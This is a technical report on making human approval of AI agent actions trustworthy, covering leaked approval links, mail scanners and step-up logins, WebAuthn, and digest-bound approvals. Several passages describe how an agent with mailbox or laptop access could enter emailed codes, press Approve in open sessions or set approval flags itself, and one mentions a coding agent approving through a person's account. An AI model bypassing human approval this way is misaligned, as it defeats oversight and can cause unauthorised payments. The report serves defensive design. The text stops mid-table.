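The largest study of badly made links concerns text messages, in which companies often shorten addresses to save space. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) collected 33 million messages from public SMS gateways, websites that lend out disposable phone numbers and display whatever those numbers receive. The researchers used the gateways as a proxy for other ways a text message can be exposed, such as a hijacked phone number or a malicious app. They then used a language model and two human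 reviewers to identify which of 322,949 different links led to someone's personal data.

They confirmed 701 such links, belonging to 177 services. At 172 of the services (97%), a visitor needed only the link to see the data. Some links opened half-completed loan applications with bank account numbers. At 20 services, a stranger with the link could also change the person's details or use the account. At iHire, a job site that has since fixed the fault, the stranger could change the account's password.

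At 125 services the secrets were also too short, with fewer than 64 bits, so a leak of one link could endanger other customers. The researchers tested this with at most ten attempts per link and reached another person's record at 13 services. Five services asked for something extra before showing the most sensitive information, typically a fact such as a date of birth or postcode, but four of them put no effective limit on wrong answers.

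About 46% of the 701 links were at least two years old, and some dated from 2019. The researchers waited at least a year before visiting the links, to exclude login codes and other short-lived messages. They therefore found only links that companies had never switched off, and the study can't show what share of all links stay active that long. It does show that many companies, including 19 in finance, ignore advice that has been public for a decade.

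Danish told CyberWire's *Research Saturday 1.31.26* (2026) that sites check private links less strictly because of an "implicit trust that only the intended users will access the link." The researchers sent companies 150 reports about the problem and received 18 responses. Seven services fixed it, and one company had assumed that the report was a scam.

AgentValet's approval links work once and expire within a day, so they would not have lasted long enough to appear in this study. Single use and expiry protect well against a stranger who finds an old message, but much less if the link leaks on the day it arrives.

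### Scanners that publish links

A company's own security software can leak a link within minutes of delivery. Many companies automatically submit the links in employees' email to a URL scanning service, which opens each one and looks for malware or phishing. Some of these services then publish the addresses, partly to share information about threats (Theobald, 2026, *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor*). An approval link could be published this way before the finance manager has read the email.

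In *LEAKYLINKS*, Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues identified six services that publish full web addresses and collected 2.29 million of them over three weeks. Their software visited links soon after publication, so it reached some that would have expired if it had waited as long as the text-message researchers did. It found 4,417 links that exposed private information, including visa applications and invoices, and a manual check of 300 of these confirmed 291. Of the 4,417 links, 761 led to pages for logging in, verifying an account or resetting a password.

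To find out whether anyone reads the public lists, the researchers submitted links to decoy pages that nobody could have found otherwise. The decoys drew 2,710 visits from 1,081 network addresses, not counting the first visit to each page, which probably came from the scanner. More than a third of the visits came from addresses that a threat database had already flagged as suspicious. Strangers clearly collect and open these links, though the researchers can't prove that any visitor meant harm.

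Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, searched 6.1 million addresses from scanning services, web archives and sites where people share text. Among 12,331 possible leaks, they found 26 password-reset links and 12 open sessions on electronic signature services, where a stranger could view or change documents such as job offers and order contracts. The researchers found only 12 such sessions and searched where they expected sensitive links, so the count is weak evidence of how often this happens. But of all the leaks in these studies, signing sessions are the most similar to approval links, because in both cases a stranger's action could be recorded under someone else's name.

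As with a forwarded email, making a link single-use doesn't help if the wrong person clicks it first. Mustafa suggests that websites shorten the life of sensitive links or ask visitors for something more than the link, and that scanning services stop displaying such links by default. The researchers estimate that more than 99% of scanned addresses could remain public.

### Scanners that answer the request

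If opening an approval link is enough to approve a payment, a scanner that opens the link will approve the payment, even if it never publishes the link.

Ocando Espinoza, in *Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks*, reports that email scanners used by some customers of Atlassian's service-desk software followed the "Approve" and "Decline" links in notification emails, deciding requests with no human involved. This happened when companies chose to let approvers use those links without signing in. Kwitny (2023), in *Possible major problem with MS Defender scanning/clicking links*, reports the same problem with an organisation's own approval emails. After logging network addresses, Kwitny concluded that Microsoft's Defender security software was opening and submitting the links.

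A user in a support thread, *Email links being scanned 30/40 minutes after recieving them*, described scanning software that opened approval links more than half an hour after the email arrived. Scanners can also use up a link that works only once. The Plugin People's *Security Scanners consuming one time links* explains that some approvers always see a warning when they click, even though the approval has gone through, because the scanner opened the link first and used up the token. These reports come from forum posts and suppliers' support pages, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

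Opening a link sends a GET request, which by convention only fetches something. Submitting a form normally sends a POST request, which may change something. Scanners, link previews and browsers that load pages in advance rely on this convention when they open links that nobody has clicked.

The TAG's draft already contained the rule that a GET request to a capability URL should not have side effects, such as deleting something. Hoffman-Andrews pointed out that emailed "confirm email" and "unsubscribe" links commonly break this rule, because they usually act as soon as someone opens them. Tennison (2014) revised the document in response. The final version keeps the rule but adds a note that people can open emailed links only through a GET request. According to the note, this makes some protections impossible or inconvenient, so sites should use others, such as rapid expiry.

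Rapid expiry is poor protection against a scanner, which often arrives before the person does. A better solution is to let the GET request display a page and have a button on that page send a POST request. For the $48,000 payment, it would work like this:

1. The finance manager opens the link. The server looks up the payment and displays it, but records no decision and leaves the link active.
2. The manager reads the details and presses "Approve" or "Reject."
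3. The button sends a POST request with the secret and the manager's choice. The server records the decision and cancels the link in one operation, so that two clicks at the same moment can't both count.
4. Anyone who opens the link afterwards sees only that someone has decided the request.

If a scanner opens the link first, it loads the page from step 1, and the manager later sees the same page. Built's *Preventing Buttons from Being Auto-Clicked in Emailed PTO Requests* describes a confirmation step like this for time-off requests. Customers can instead ask their IT department to exempt Built's emails from scanning, but this depends on every customer's IT department and removes a protection against phishing. Adding one click seems worthwhile to avoid both problems.

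The extra click still doesn't prove that a person clicked. Kwitny reported that Defender submitted the links as well as opening them, and 187 of the visits to Mustafa and colleagues' decoy pages involved submitting a form, pressing a button or choosing from a menu. Ocando Espinoza therefore suggests a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, as another possible safeguard. Until Atlassian changes the product, the recommended workaround is to make approvers sign in, which stops a scanner because it has no account.

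## What happens when the agent can read the approver's messages?

A sign-in page that stops a mail scanner may not stop a personal AI agent, because users often connect these agents to their own accounts. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that works across the apps a person uses every day. According to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*, those apps can include email and payments, though users choose which ones to connect. OpenAI's *Gmail* describes a plugin that reviews a user's messages to prepare replies and list action items.

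Using an approval link or one-time code shows only that someone could read the channel it was sent through. In the leaks described so far, a stranger or security software read a message that nobody meant to share with them. Here the user deliberately gives the agent access to their messages, because an assistant that can't read email is not much use, and the agent then receives each link and code at the same time as the user.

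The agent that reads the message may not be the one that asked for approval. Suppose the finance manager has a personal agent that handles routine email. The company's invoice agent asks to pay the $48,000, and the gate emails the manager a link. The personal agent could open the link, press "Approve" and file the message before the manager sees it, and the log would still show the manager's address.

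### A spending cap behind an emailed code

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers wallets that an AI agent can spend from by itself. According to Circle's *Agent Wallets*, the user keeps custody of the money and can cap each payment as well as the total for a day, a week and a month. If the user sets no limits, the agent can spend 100 USDC (about $100) a month. Circle checks each request against the caps and rejects any that exceeds them, so the agent can't overspend by ignoring an instruction.

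The caps protect the user only if the agent can't raise them. Circle therefore requires the user to approve each change to the spending policy with a one-time code sent by email, separate from the login code. A login lasts 28 days, during which the agent can make payments within the caps without another code.

In May 2026, Circle's instructions for agents stated that changing a limit "requires human OTP," meaning a one-time password from a person. But in the procedure that followed, the agent started the command, asked the person for the six-digit code and entered it. The agent also typed the new limits. The instructions told it to confirm them with the user first, but nothing checked that it did. Unless the email containing the code also stated the new limits, a user who had agreed to a daily cap of $500 would have given the agent the same code if it had typed 5,000.

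*agent-wallet-policy* (2026), another set of Circle's instructions, listed in the public directory skills.sh, has the person run the command in their own terminal. This is better because the person sees the limits and the agent never handles the code. But it makes no difference if the agent can get the code from the mailbox.

In May, Circle's login page described inbox access almost as a convenience, since an agent that had it "can authenticate on your behalf and perform all wallet operations." Circle now warns on that page, "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." It explains that anyone who can read the inbox can log in and change the spending policies, and it asks users to enter the code themselves.

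Circle added the warning after five researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale reported the problem on September 22, 2026. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, found that some but not all AI models with mailbox access got past a gate that relied on an emailed code. They consider the warning sensible but object that it leaves users responsible for keeping the agent out of the inbox. Even a careful user may overlook another way in, such as a browser still signed in to the mail account. They want the service to enforce the separation.

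Until it does, a user can log in to the wallet with a separate email address that the agent can't access, since Circle sends the codes to the login address. This takes a few minutes to set up, but it protects only users who understand the problem.

Like Circle, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase emails the user a code, though Coinbase's code is for logging in to its agent wallet, not for raising a cap. According to Coinbase's instructions, an agent that can open the user's mailbox can get the code there, and any other agent should ask the user for it. Here too, the agent can supply a code that would normally come from a person.

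### NIST's rule on emailed codes

NIST had ruled out emailed codes as a form of authentication more than a year before Circle added its warning. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, covers out-of-band authentication. In the familiar version, a person logs in on a computer and the service sends a code to their phone through a second channel. Typing the code into the computer shows that the person controls the phone.

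The guidelines state that "Email SHALL NOT be used for out-of-band authentication." The reasons given are that someone might open the mailbox with only a password, intercept the message in transit or on a mail server, or reroute it, for example by falsifying the internet records that direct mail to the right server.

NIST exempts codes that confirm an email address and codes for recovering an account. Circle's second code does neither, so a government service that followed the guidelines could not use a code like it to authenticate the person making a change. As a private company, Circle does not have to follow the guidelines.

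Another requirement in the same passage fits this case well, although none of the three reasons mentions an AI agent. NIST allows both channels to end on one device, as long as the device does not leak information from one to the other without the person logging in taking part. An agent that reads a code in the mailbox and types it into a login page causes such a leak.

Some obvious fixes also fail this requirement. Sending the code by text message doesn't help a user whose agent can read text messages. Opening the email on a phone doesn't help either if the agent can read the same mailbox from a laptop.

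### What the service needs to know

Perhaps a cleverer exchange of messages could make approval safe even on a computer that the agent controls. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that none can. Their model has three parties:

- The human decides whether to approve.
- The platform is the computer system on which the agent runs. The agent controls it completely, and every message between the human and the service passes through it.
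- The service carries out the action if it accepts the approval. It is honest and does exactly what the human approved.

In the invoice example, the human is the finance manager, the platform is the manager's laptop and mailbox, and the service is the company's payments service.

An approval protocol is a set of instructions for all three parties. It begins with enrollment, when the service receives verification data, *vk*. Later, when the human approves a message *m*, such as "pay $48,000 to this account," the protocol gives the service a proof, *π*. The service then computes Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*), which equals 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.

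Breckenridge and colleagues require such a protocol to have two properties. Completeness means that the protocol works when nobody interferes. If all parties follow their instructions and the human approves *m*, then Verify(*vk*, *m*, *π*) = 1.

Approval-binding means that the agent cannot produce an approval the human didn't give. The agent may run any program on the platform and start as many approval requests as it likes. Even so, for every message *m\** and proof *π\** that it can produce,

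if Verify(*vk*, *m\**, *π\**) = 1, then the human received a request for *m\** and approved it.

Either property, approval-binding or completeness, is easy to achieve alone. A payments service that rejects everything is approval-binding, since it never accepts a false approval, and one that accepts everything is complete. Approval-binding also has to hold if the agent interferes during enrollment. Otherwise the agent could register its own key under the manager's name and use it to approve payments from then on.

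### Why the agent can always stand in for the person

The proof is short. Take any complete protocol in which all messages between the manager and the payments service pass through the platform.

1. The protocol specifies how the manager should respond to each message, for instance by copying a code from an email into a web page. The agent writes a program that responds in the same way.
2. From enrollment onward, the agent sends this program every message meant for the manager.
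3. The agent starts a request for the $48,000 payment. When the service asks for approval, the agent has the program answer yes.
4. The service receives exactly the messages it would have received from a manager who approved. Because the protocol is complete, the service must accept them.
5. The real manager never saw a request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

The argument applies whatever the messages contain. A longer code, a second email or a shorter time limit would change the steps the agent's program has to carry out, but the agent could still carry them out. The result would hold even if the manager could do cryptographic calculations without a computer.

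In the model, the manager can't have a password that the agent doesn't know, because nobody starts with a secret and the agent can see any password the manager sets up through the laptop. The proof would no longer apply if a bank clerk handed over the password in person, since the password would have traveled outside the platform. But the manager would eventually type that password into the laptop to approve some harmless payment, and the agent could then reuse it to approve a different one.

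The proof assumes that the agent can do anything the protocol asks of the manager, so it also wouldn't apply to a protocol that used a puzzle only people could solve. Relying on such a puzzle seems unwise, though, because AI models are improving quickly.

Breckenridge and colleagues assume that an agent will control a whole laptop. It is fair to doubt this, and they acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They defend it on the grounds that agents have already escaped from restricted environments and that people are building them into more and more kinds of computer. In the Circle case, the agent needs access only to one mailbox and the wallet's commands.

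The proof also doesn't show that any particular agent will cheat. An emailed code can still prevent many ordinary mistakes, since a well-behaved agent will wait for its user, who may notice that an amount is wrong. But this protection depends on the good behavior of the agent that the code is supposed to restrain. If someone has deceived the agent, or it is pursuing the wrong goal, the company can't count on the code to stop it.

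### Adding something the agent can't reach

The solution is to add a fourth party, which Breckenridge and colleagues call a trusted entity. It is honest, the agent doesn't control it, and it can keep secrets and sign messages. It could be a separate device that the manager carries, or a place such as a bank branch.

A trusted entity is not enough by itself, because the agent may be able to interfere with its messages. The researchers work out which types of channel the entity needs. On an authentic channel, the agent can read messages but can't change them or add its own. On a confidential channel, it can add messages but can't read those sent by others. A secure channel is both authentic and confidential. The agent can block or delay messages on all three.

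The main theorem is that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if the trusted entity meets two conditions. It can meet each condition in either of two ways. The table applies the conditions to a device the finance manager carries.

| Channels | At least one of these must hold | If neither holds |
|---|---|---|
| Between the device and the manager | The device can show the manager something the agent can't read, or the manager can send the device something the agent can't forge | The agent answers the device in the manager's place |
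| Between the device and the payments service | The service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge | The agent pretends to be the device, and the service enrolls the impostor |

The conditions are necessary because an agent that can read what one party receives and forge what that party sends can repeat the trick from the earlier proof. The researchers show that the conditions are also sufficient by constructing a working protocol for every combination.

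In one of these, the device has a screen that the agent can't read. At enrollment, the device creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. It sends the public key to the payments service over a channel on which the agent can't forge messages. The $48,000 payment then works as follows:

1. The payments service sends the payment details to the device by way of the laptop.
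2. The device shows the details on its screen with a new random code.
3. To approve, the manager types the details and the code into the laptop, which passes them to the device.
4. The device checks that it issued this code for these details. It then signs the details and returns the signature through the laptop.
5. The payments service checks the signature with the public key and makes the payment.

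The agent handles nearly every message here but can't approve the payment, because it doesn't see the code until the manager has decided. If it changes the account number in step 1, the manager's screen shows the changed number, and any signature will be for that number only. The agent might get a false request onto the screen, but the code in that request won't match any that the device issued.

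If the agent can read the device's screen but can't press its keys, the manager can instead enter the payment details on the device. The device then signs what the manager entered.

Circle's emailed code fails both conditions when the agent can read the mailbox. The agent can see the code and type anything the user could type, so it can answer in the user's place. The mailbox also has no key that Circle could use to check where an answer came from.

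A mailbox that the agent couldn't read would be much better. An email that stated the exact change next to its code could then do roughly the same job as the device's private screen. But Circle can't tell who or what reads a customer's mail, and Breckenridge and colleagues count only the properties of a channel that the service can verify. Few existing devices qualify by that standard, although the researchers built a prototype, Countersign, that meets both conditions on certain phones and hardware wallets.

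### What the proof leaves out

Approval-binding is a narrow guarantee, as Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge, because the service decides which actions need approval. Circle, for example, requires a code for a new spending cap but not for a payment under the existing one. If the company's payments service required approval for payments but let the agent change a supplier's bank details without it, the protocol could be approval-binding and the $48,000 could still go to a thief.

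The model also does not cover whether the human understood the request. A manager who approves forty payments in a row without reading them still meets the definition each time. The researchers leave the wording and layout of requests to whoever builds the application.

Another gap is that the agent can delay messages. If the manager approves the payment on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the bank details are false, the agent could still deliver the signed approval on Wednesday. The definition also doesn't rule out using one approval twice. The researchers suggest adding a unique number to each message to prevent reuse, and a company would also need an expiry time.

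The guarantee also depends on the agent being unable to alter the service. Many approval gates are part of the program that runs the agent and record approval as a true-or-false value. An agent that controls the computer running that program could set the value itself. To protect files on the same computer, a company would first have to put them behind a separate service that the agent can't alter.

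Finally, the model has only one human and one device, so it can't show which person approved. A valid signature from the finance manager's device shows the payments service that whoever was using the device approved the payment. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the company has already linked the device to the right person, for example by enrolling it from a session the manager logged in to before the agent had control of the laptop. The manager could still lend the device to a colleague, and the researchers note that only a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, at every approval would prevent that.

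## What does a login or a security key prove about an approval?

The proof by Breckenridge and colleagues assumes the company has already linked a device to the finance manager. Companies usually make that link through a login, which also supplies the name in the approval log. A login can be good evidence of who was at the keyboard and when, but it provides almost no information about the payment.

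### What the identity service tells the approval page

With single sign-on (SSO), people log in through one central identity service that vouches for them to other services. Many identity services use OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth. Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2*, define its messages. In its most secure common form, a login to approve the $48,000 payment works like this:

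1. The manager opens the request. The approval site redirects the browser to the identity service, along with the site's own identifier, a return address and a random value called a nonce.
2. The identity service checks that the return address exactly matches one that the company registered in advance. It then asks the manager to log in, or finds that the manager is already logged in.
3. The identity service sends the browser back to the approval site with a short code.
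4. The site's server exchanges the code for an ID token, which is a signed statement about the login. The token goes directly from one server to the other, so malicious software in the browser can't read it.
5. The server checks the signature, the expiry time and the nonce, and checks that the identity service issued the token for this site.

The token's main fields might look like this:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
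|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The company's identity service | Who made the statement |
| `sub` | 24400320 | Which account logged in |
| `aud` | The approval site | Which site the statement is for |
| `iat` | 4:10 p.m. | When the service issued the token |
| `auth_time` | 8:55 a.m. | When the user last logged in |
| `acr` | A label that both sides have agreed on | What standard the login met |
| `amr` | Password and one-time code | Which methods the user used |

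The account number is better for a log than an email address because the identity service never reassigns it, while a company may give a departed manager's address to a successor. The last three fields are optional unless the site requests a login time, so by default the site may receive the user's identity but not the time or method of login.

In the example, the manager logged in at 8:55 and opened the request at 4:10. The manager may not have seen a login page at 4:10, because the identity service still had a session open for that browser. The site therefore received a new token that described a login from more than seven hours earlier. In the meantime, the manager could have gone home and left the browser to a colleague or an agent.

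### Asking for a fresh login

The approval site can require a recent login by sending a maximum age, such as 300 seconds. If the last login is older than that, the identity service must try to make the manager log in again. The token must include the login time. A maximum age of zero forces a new login every time. Asking a logged-in user to prove their identity again before a sensitive action is called step-up authentication.

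The service that detects a risky action is often not the one that handles logins. The payments service receives the $48,000 amount and the account number, but the identity service receives only a request for access to payments. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), also known as RFC 9470, standardizes a way for the two to work together. If the login behind a request is too weak or too old, the payments service rejects the request with an error that specifies what kind of login is required. The program that made the request then sends the user to the identity service, gets a new token and tries again.

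The payments service can ask for a stronger login, a more recent one, or both. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes in *RFC 9470 explained* (2026) that only the request for a more recent login is binding under OpenID Connect. The identity service may ignore the request for a stronger login and return a valid token describing the weaker login that the user already had. A payments service that checks only for a new token would then release the money. Bertocci and Campbell recommend that the identity service return an error in this case but don't require it, so the payments service should check the `acr` field itself.

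Programs also renew their tokens with no person involved. The login time should stay the same through every renewal, but some products have got this wrong. WorkOS reports that Better Auth, another login product, restarted its freshness window at each renewal until version 1.6, so a session could count as fresh indefinitely.

Agents mostly can't use RFC 9470 yet. Many reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. According to WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), very few MCP clients can handle a demand for a new login mid-session. The rest pass it to the model as a generic error, and the model may apologize and try something else. WorkOS's product doesn't document a maximum-age setting for the login address that MCP clients use. Some identity software suppliers do support RFC 9470, including Authlete, as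 its *RFC 9470 OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* describes.

WorkOS therefore recommends an approval page in the browser. The agent's tool call returns a link to the page, where the right user must log in, as with Auth0's emailed links. The page checks how recent the login is when it loads and again when the user clicks, because someone may leave the page open. In WorkOS's example, granting admin access requires a login within the last 120 seconds, and deleting a whole environment requires a new login. The company stores the login time with the approval, so an auditor can see when the approver last proved their identity.

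MCP also lets a tool ask the user a question inside the chat. WorkOS thinks this is useful for confirming what the user wants, but the answer can't verify who the user is, because it comes back through the program that made the request.

### Approving on a separate device

OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) moves the login to another device, usually a phone. In *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) had in mind customers who phone a call center, visit a bank teller or pay in a shop. The design also suits an agent that works overnight, because nobody has to be at a browser when the request begins.

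1. The company's invoice system proves its own identity to the identity service and says whose approval it needs.
2. The identity service immediately returns a request number, then contacts the manager's phone.
3. The manager authenticates on the phone and accepts or refuses.
4. The invoice system gets the result, either by checking repeatedly or by waiting for the identity service to notify it.

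The request can include a "binding message." Fernandez and colleagues intended this mainly as a code that appears on both devices, so that a customer at a till can check that the request on the phone is for the right purchase. When an agent is working overnight, the manager has no second screen to compare. A description of the action would be more useful, although the message has to be short and in plain characters. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires the message and uses it to state the purpose of the request.

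Several identity services offer CIBA in 2026. Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* documents it for one of the company's products, and the Belgian service itsme supports a version that partners can set up by contacting its staff. A company whose identity service lacks CIBA would have to switch services or build something similar.

A personal agent that can press buttons on the manager's phone could still accept the prompt there.

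People also accept prompts they shouldn't, even when the prompts go to the right person. In September 2022, Uber reported that an attacker, who had probably bought a contractor's password, repeatedly tried to log in to the contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached several internal systems.

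This mistake is easier to make when an agent sends genuine prompts all day. As an optional defense, CIBA can require a secret code from the user before the identity service sends a prompt. A customer at a till can type the code, but an unattended agent would have to store it, so the code would no longer show that anyone was expecting the prompt.

### What a security key signs

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) defines how websites use security keys and passkeys. The standard is usually called WebAuthn. When the manager enrolls a security key, it creates a key pair for the approval site and gives the site the public key. A later login works as follows:

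1. The site's server generates a random challenge, which is 32 bytes long in W3C's examples, and sends it to the browser.
2. The browser creates a small record called the client data. It contains the challenge, the address of the page that asked, and a label showing that this is a login and not an enrollment.
3. The browser computes a hash of the client data, a short value that changes if any part of the data changes. It passes the hash to the security key along with the site's domain.
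4. The security key looks for a private key that it created for that domain, and stops if it has none.
5. The manager touches the device and, if the site requires it, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
6. The security key signs the hash together with some data of its own. The server checks the signature with the public key, then checks that the challenge and the page's address are the expected ones.

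In symbols,

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data)),

where ‖ means that the second item directly follows the first, and SHA-256 is the method of computing the hash. The authenticator data is what the security key adds, and for a login it is usually 37 bytes long. Together, the two parts contain the following:

| Signed item | Who supplies it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
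| Challenge | The site | The signature is new and not a copy of an old one |
| Type of request | The browser | This is a login, not an enrollment |
| Page address | The browser | Which page asked for the signature |
| Hash of the domain (32 bytes) | The security key | Which site the private key belongs to |
| Flags (1 byte) | The security key | Whether someone touched the device, whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint, and whether the private key can be backed up |
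| Counter (4 bytes) | The security key | On devices that support it, the number rises with each use, which can reveal a cloned device |

The address check protects against look-alike login pages. Suppose a thief copies the company's login page to a slightly misspelled address and relays everything the manager enters to the real site. The thief could use a password or one-time code straight away. With a security key, the browser supplies the misspelled domain, for which the device has no private key, so the thief gets no signature to relay. This works even if the manager doesn't notice the misspelling.

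The signed data doesn't include a payee or an amount. W3C says the signature represents consent to "a specific transaction, such as logging in, or completing a purchase," and its definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt. But most security keys have no screen, so the computer displays the prompt. If an agent controls the computer, the manager may believe the touch is for a $90 refund when the challenge belongs to the $48,000 payment. The signature proves that someone touched the key, but not what they thought they were approving. To show that, the signature must cover the payment details, and the person must see those details on a screen the agent can't alter.

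A touch also doesn't show who touched the key. Anyone who finds it plugged into the manager's laptop can touch it. A PIN or fingerprint check is better evidence, but WebAuthn's default setting for this check is "preferred", so a login can succeed without it. A company that wants the check for approvals has to change the setting to "required" and confirm that the user-verified flag is set in the response.

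Even then, W3C notes that the check doesn't identify the user to the site. It indicates that the same user has come back, but several people may count as that user if they know the same PIN or have enrolled their fingerprints on the same device.

### After the login

After a user logs in, a site normally gives the browser a cookie so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. An ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, so if malicious software copies it, a thief can continue the session on another computer, and the site's records will still show a login with a security key. Earlier versions of WebAuthn included a field for Token Binding, a protocol meant to tie tokens such as cookies to the browser that received them, but W3C doesn't expect anyone to use it with the current version.

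An agent that operates the manager's browser can press "Approve" in a session the manager left open, without stealing the cookie, much as the coding agent at Bashi AI submitted approvals through Manji's account. A recent login only partly prevents this, because the agent could act during the two minutes after the manager logged in for another reason.

The approval site should therefore ask the manager to touch the security key at each approval as well as at login. This takes a few seconds, and an agent with an open session then can't approve anything until a person touches the key. It won't help a manager who touches the key whenever it blinks, but there still can't be more approvals than touches.

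### Replacing a lost key

People lose security keys, so a company needs a way to let them back in. If it emails a link for enrolling a new key, anyone who can read the manager's mailbox can enroll their own key and approve payments with valid signatures. The security key then protects the account no better than the emailed link does, and that link can leak in all the ways that password-reset links do.

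Help desks can be just as weak. Okta, a login services provider, warned in August 2023 that callers had persuaded IT staff at several of its US customers to reset all the extra login factors on highly privileged accounts. After a reset, the caller can enroll a new device, and the log will record everything they do under the real account holder's name.

A passkey that syncs between devices also depends on the recovery procedure for the online account that backs it up. Someone who takes over the manager's account may be able to get the passkey as well. WebAuthn's flags indicate to the site whether a private key can be backed up and whether it currently is. A company could accept synced passkeys for viewing invoices but require a key that stays on one device for approving large payments. It should also check the device's attestation, a signed statement about its make and model, because otherwise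 it can't verify that the device reported the flags correctly.

The simplest remedy is for each approver to enroll two security keys and store one somewhere safe. W3C mentions using a separate device for backup credentials in this way. A manager who loses the first key can log in with the second, cancel the lost one and enroll a replacement, without an emailed link. The spare should require a PIN, since it may sit in a drawer for years.

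If both keys are gone, the manager can collect a new one in person from someone who checks their identity. This is harder for remote staff. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails a preconfigured key and sends a temporary PIN separately, so someone who intercepts the package can't use the key without the PIN. The same method could work for replacements, provided the company confirms the postal address and doesn't accept a new address from whoever reports the loss.

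A company can also impose a waiting period. The new key could let the manager log in immediately but not approve payments for, say, three days. During that time, the company would use contact details it already had on file to notify both the manager and a colleague, in case the manager is on vacation. Waiting is more practical for approvals than for ordinary logins, because the manager can keep working while another approver handles urgent payments.

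All three remedies fail if the emailed link still works as a fallback. The company has to turn off email recovery for approvers and test that it is off, just as Bertram recommends testing that Foundry rejects an old access key.

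## How can an approval be tied to the exact action the person saw?

A finance manager with two security keys and no email recovery can still approve the wrong payment, because the key signs a random challenge that contains no payee or amount. Action binding, which makes an approval valid for only one exact action, is separate from the choice between a link and a login. AgentValet's link needs no login but releases only the request that the agent originally submitted. Another company might require the manager to touch a security key but record only that the manager approved "the invoice run", which could cover a payment to anyone.

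### What you see is what you sign

The same problem arises with digital signatures, because the machine that displays a document is often not the one that signs it. A smart card signs whatever data a terminal sends, so a rigged terminal could display one document and send another for signature. Breckenridge and colleagues trace the problem to research from the 1990s on using smart cards at terminals the cardholders couldn't trust. Such work led to the principle "what you see is what you sign." It requires a trusted display, a screen whose contents the agent cannot alter or imitate.

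In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the principle "intrinsically wrong." They argue that a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of several possible representations of them. For example, an American reads 04/05/2026 as April 5, while a Briton reads the same bits as 4 May.

They have a point, but a system can still meet the weaker requirement that two different actions never produce the same screen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a sound approval and finds that MCP's questions inside the chat don't meet it. Two payments to different accounts, one a thousand times larger than the other, produced identical requests. MCP's specification already recommends a different method for sensitive questions.

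### The European payment rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) already requires banks in the European Union to bind approvals to payments, a requirement called dynamic linking. When a payer authenticates an online payment, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either must invalidate the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. The bank must also protect what the payer sees from tampering.

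The regulation doesn't specify how the code should cover the payee. Some banks' hardware tokens accept only digits, but international account numbers also contain letters. The European Banking Authority (EBA) answered in *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* that a code may cover a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, if the bank still meets the other requirements. A code covering only the last four digits would not reveal a change to an earlier digit, so the bank would need another check, such as linking the code to a stored copy of the payment. A company that builds its own approval gate can avoid this problem by making the code cover the whole account number.

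Banks may skip authentication for payments to payees on the payer's trusted list, but the payer must authenticate to create or change that list. The company with the invoice agent needs a similar rule for changes to a supplier's bank details.

The EU is revising its payment laws. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council adopted its position on October 29, but Parliament still had to vote before anything became law.

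### Binding the $48,000 payment

Amount and payee describe most payments well enough, but an agent may also send email, delete files or change who has access to a system. An approval gate therefore has to cover every argument of a tool call. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that does this. It runs on a server outside the agent's control, and the approver uses a passkey on a phone. With a similar gateway, the $48,000 payment would work like this:

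1. The agent asks to make the payment. The gateway writes the details in a fixed form, adds an expiry time and stores the record.
2. The gateway computes a hash of the record, called the digest. It combines the digest with a request number and a random nonce to make a challenge.
3. The gateway builds the approval screen from the stored record and sends it to the manager's phone.
4. The manager reads the screen and approves. The passkey signs the challenge.
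5. Just before paying, the gateway recomputes the digest from the payment it is about to make. It checks that this matches the digest the manager signed and that the approval hasn't expired.
6. The gateway marks the approval as used, in a single operation, and releases the payment.

The record might look like this:

`{"account":"4417209836","amount_cents":4800000,"currency":"USD","expires":"2026-12-07T17:00:00Z","payee":"Hale Supplies","tool":"pay_supplier"}`

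The fixed form matters because even an extra space would change the hash. ASU follows a standard called RFC 8785, which sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and sets how numbers are written. Writing the amount in whole cents also avoids decimals, which can hash differently in different programming languages. In a Microsoft toolkit that Kodathala and colleagues tested, three of five sample decimals would have hashed differently in a checker written in another language. Such a mismatch would block some valid approvals but wouldn't let a false one through.

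In symbols,

digest = SHA-256(record)

challenge = SHA-256(digest, request number, nonce).

This challenge replaces the purely random one in an ordinary WebAuthn login, so the manager can use a standard passkey. The signature covers the challenge, which depends, through the digest, on every digit of the account number.

Now suppose that one digit changes and the account number becomes 4417209886. About half of the digest's 256 bits will change, and the chance that the two records share a digest is about 1 in 10^77. Whether this protects the company depends on when the digit changed:

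| When the digit changes | What the manager sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
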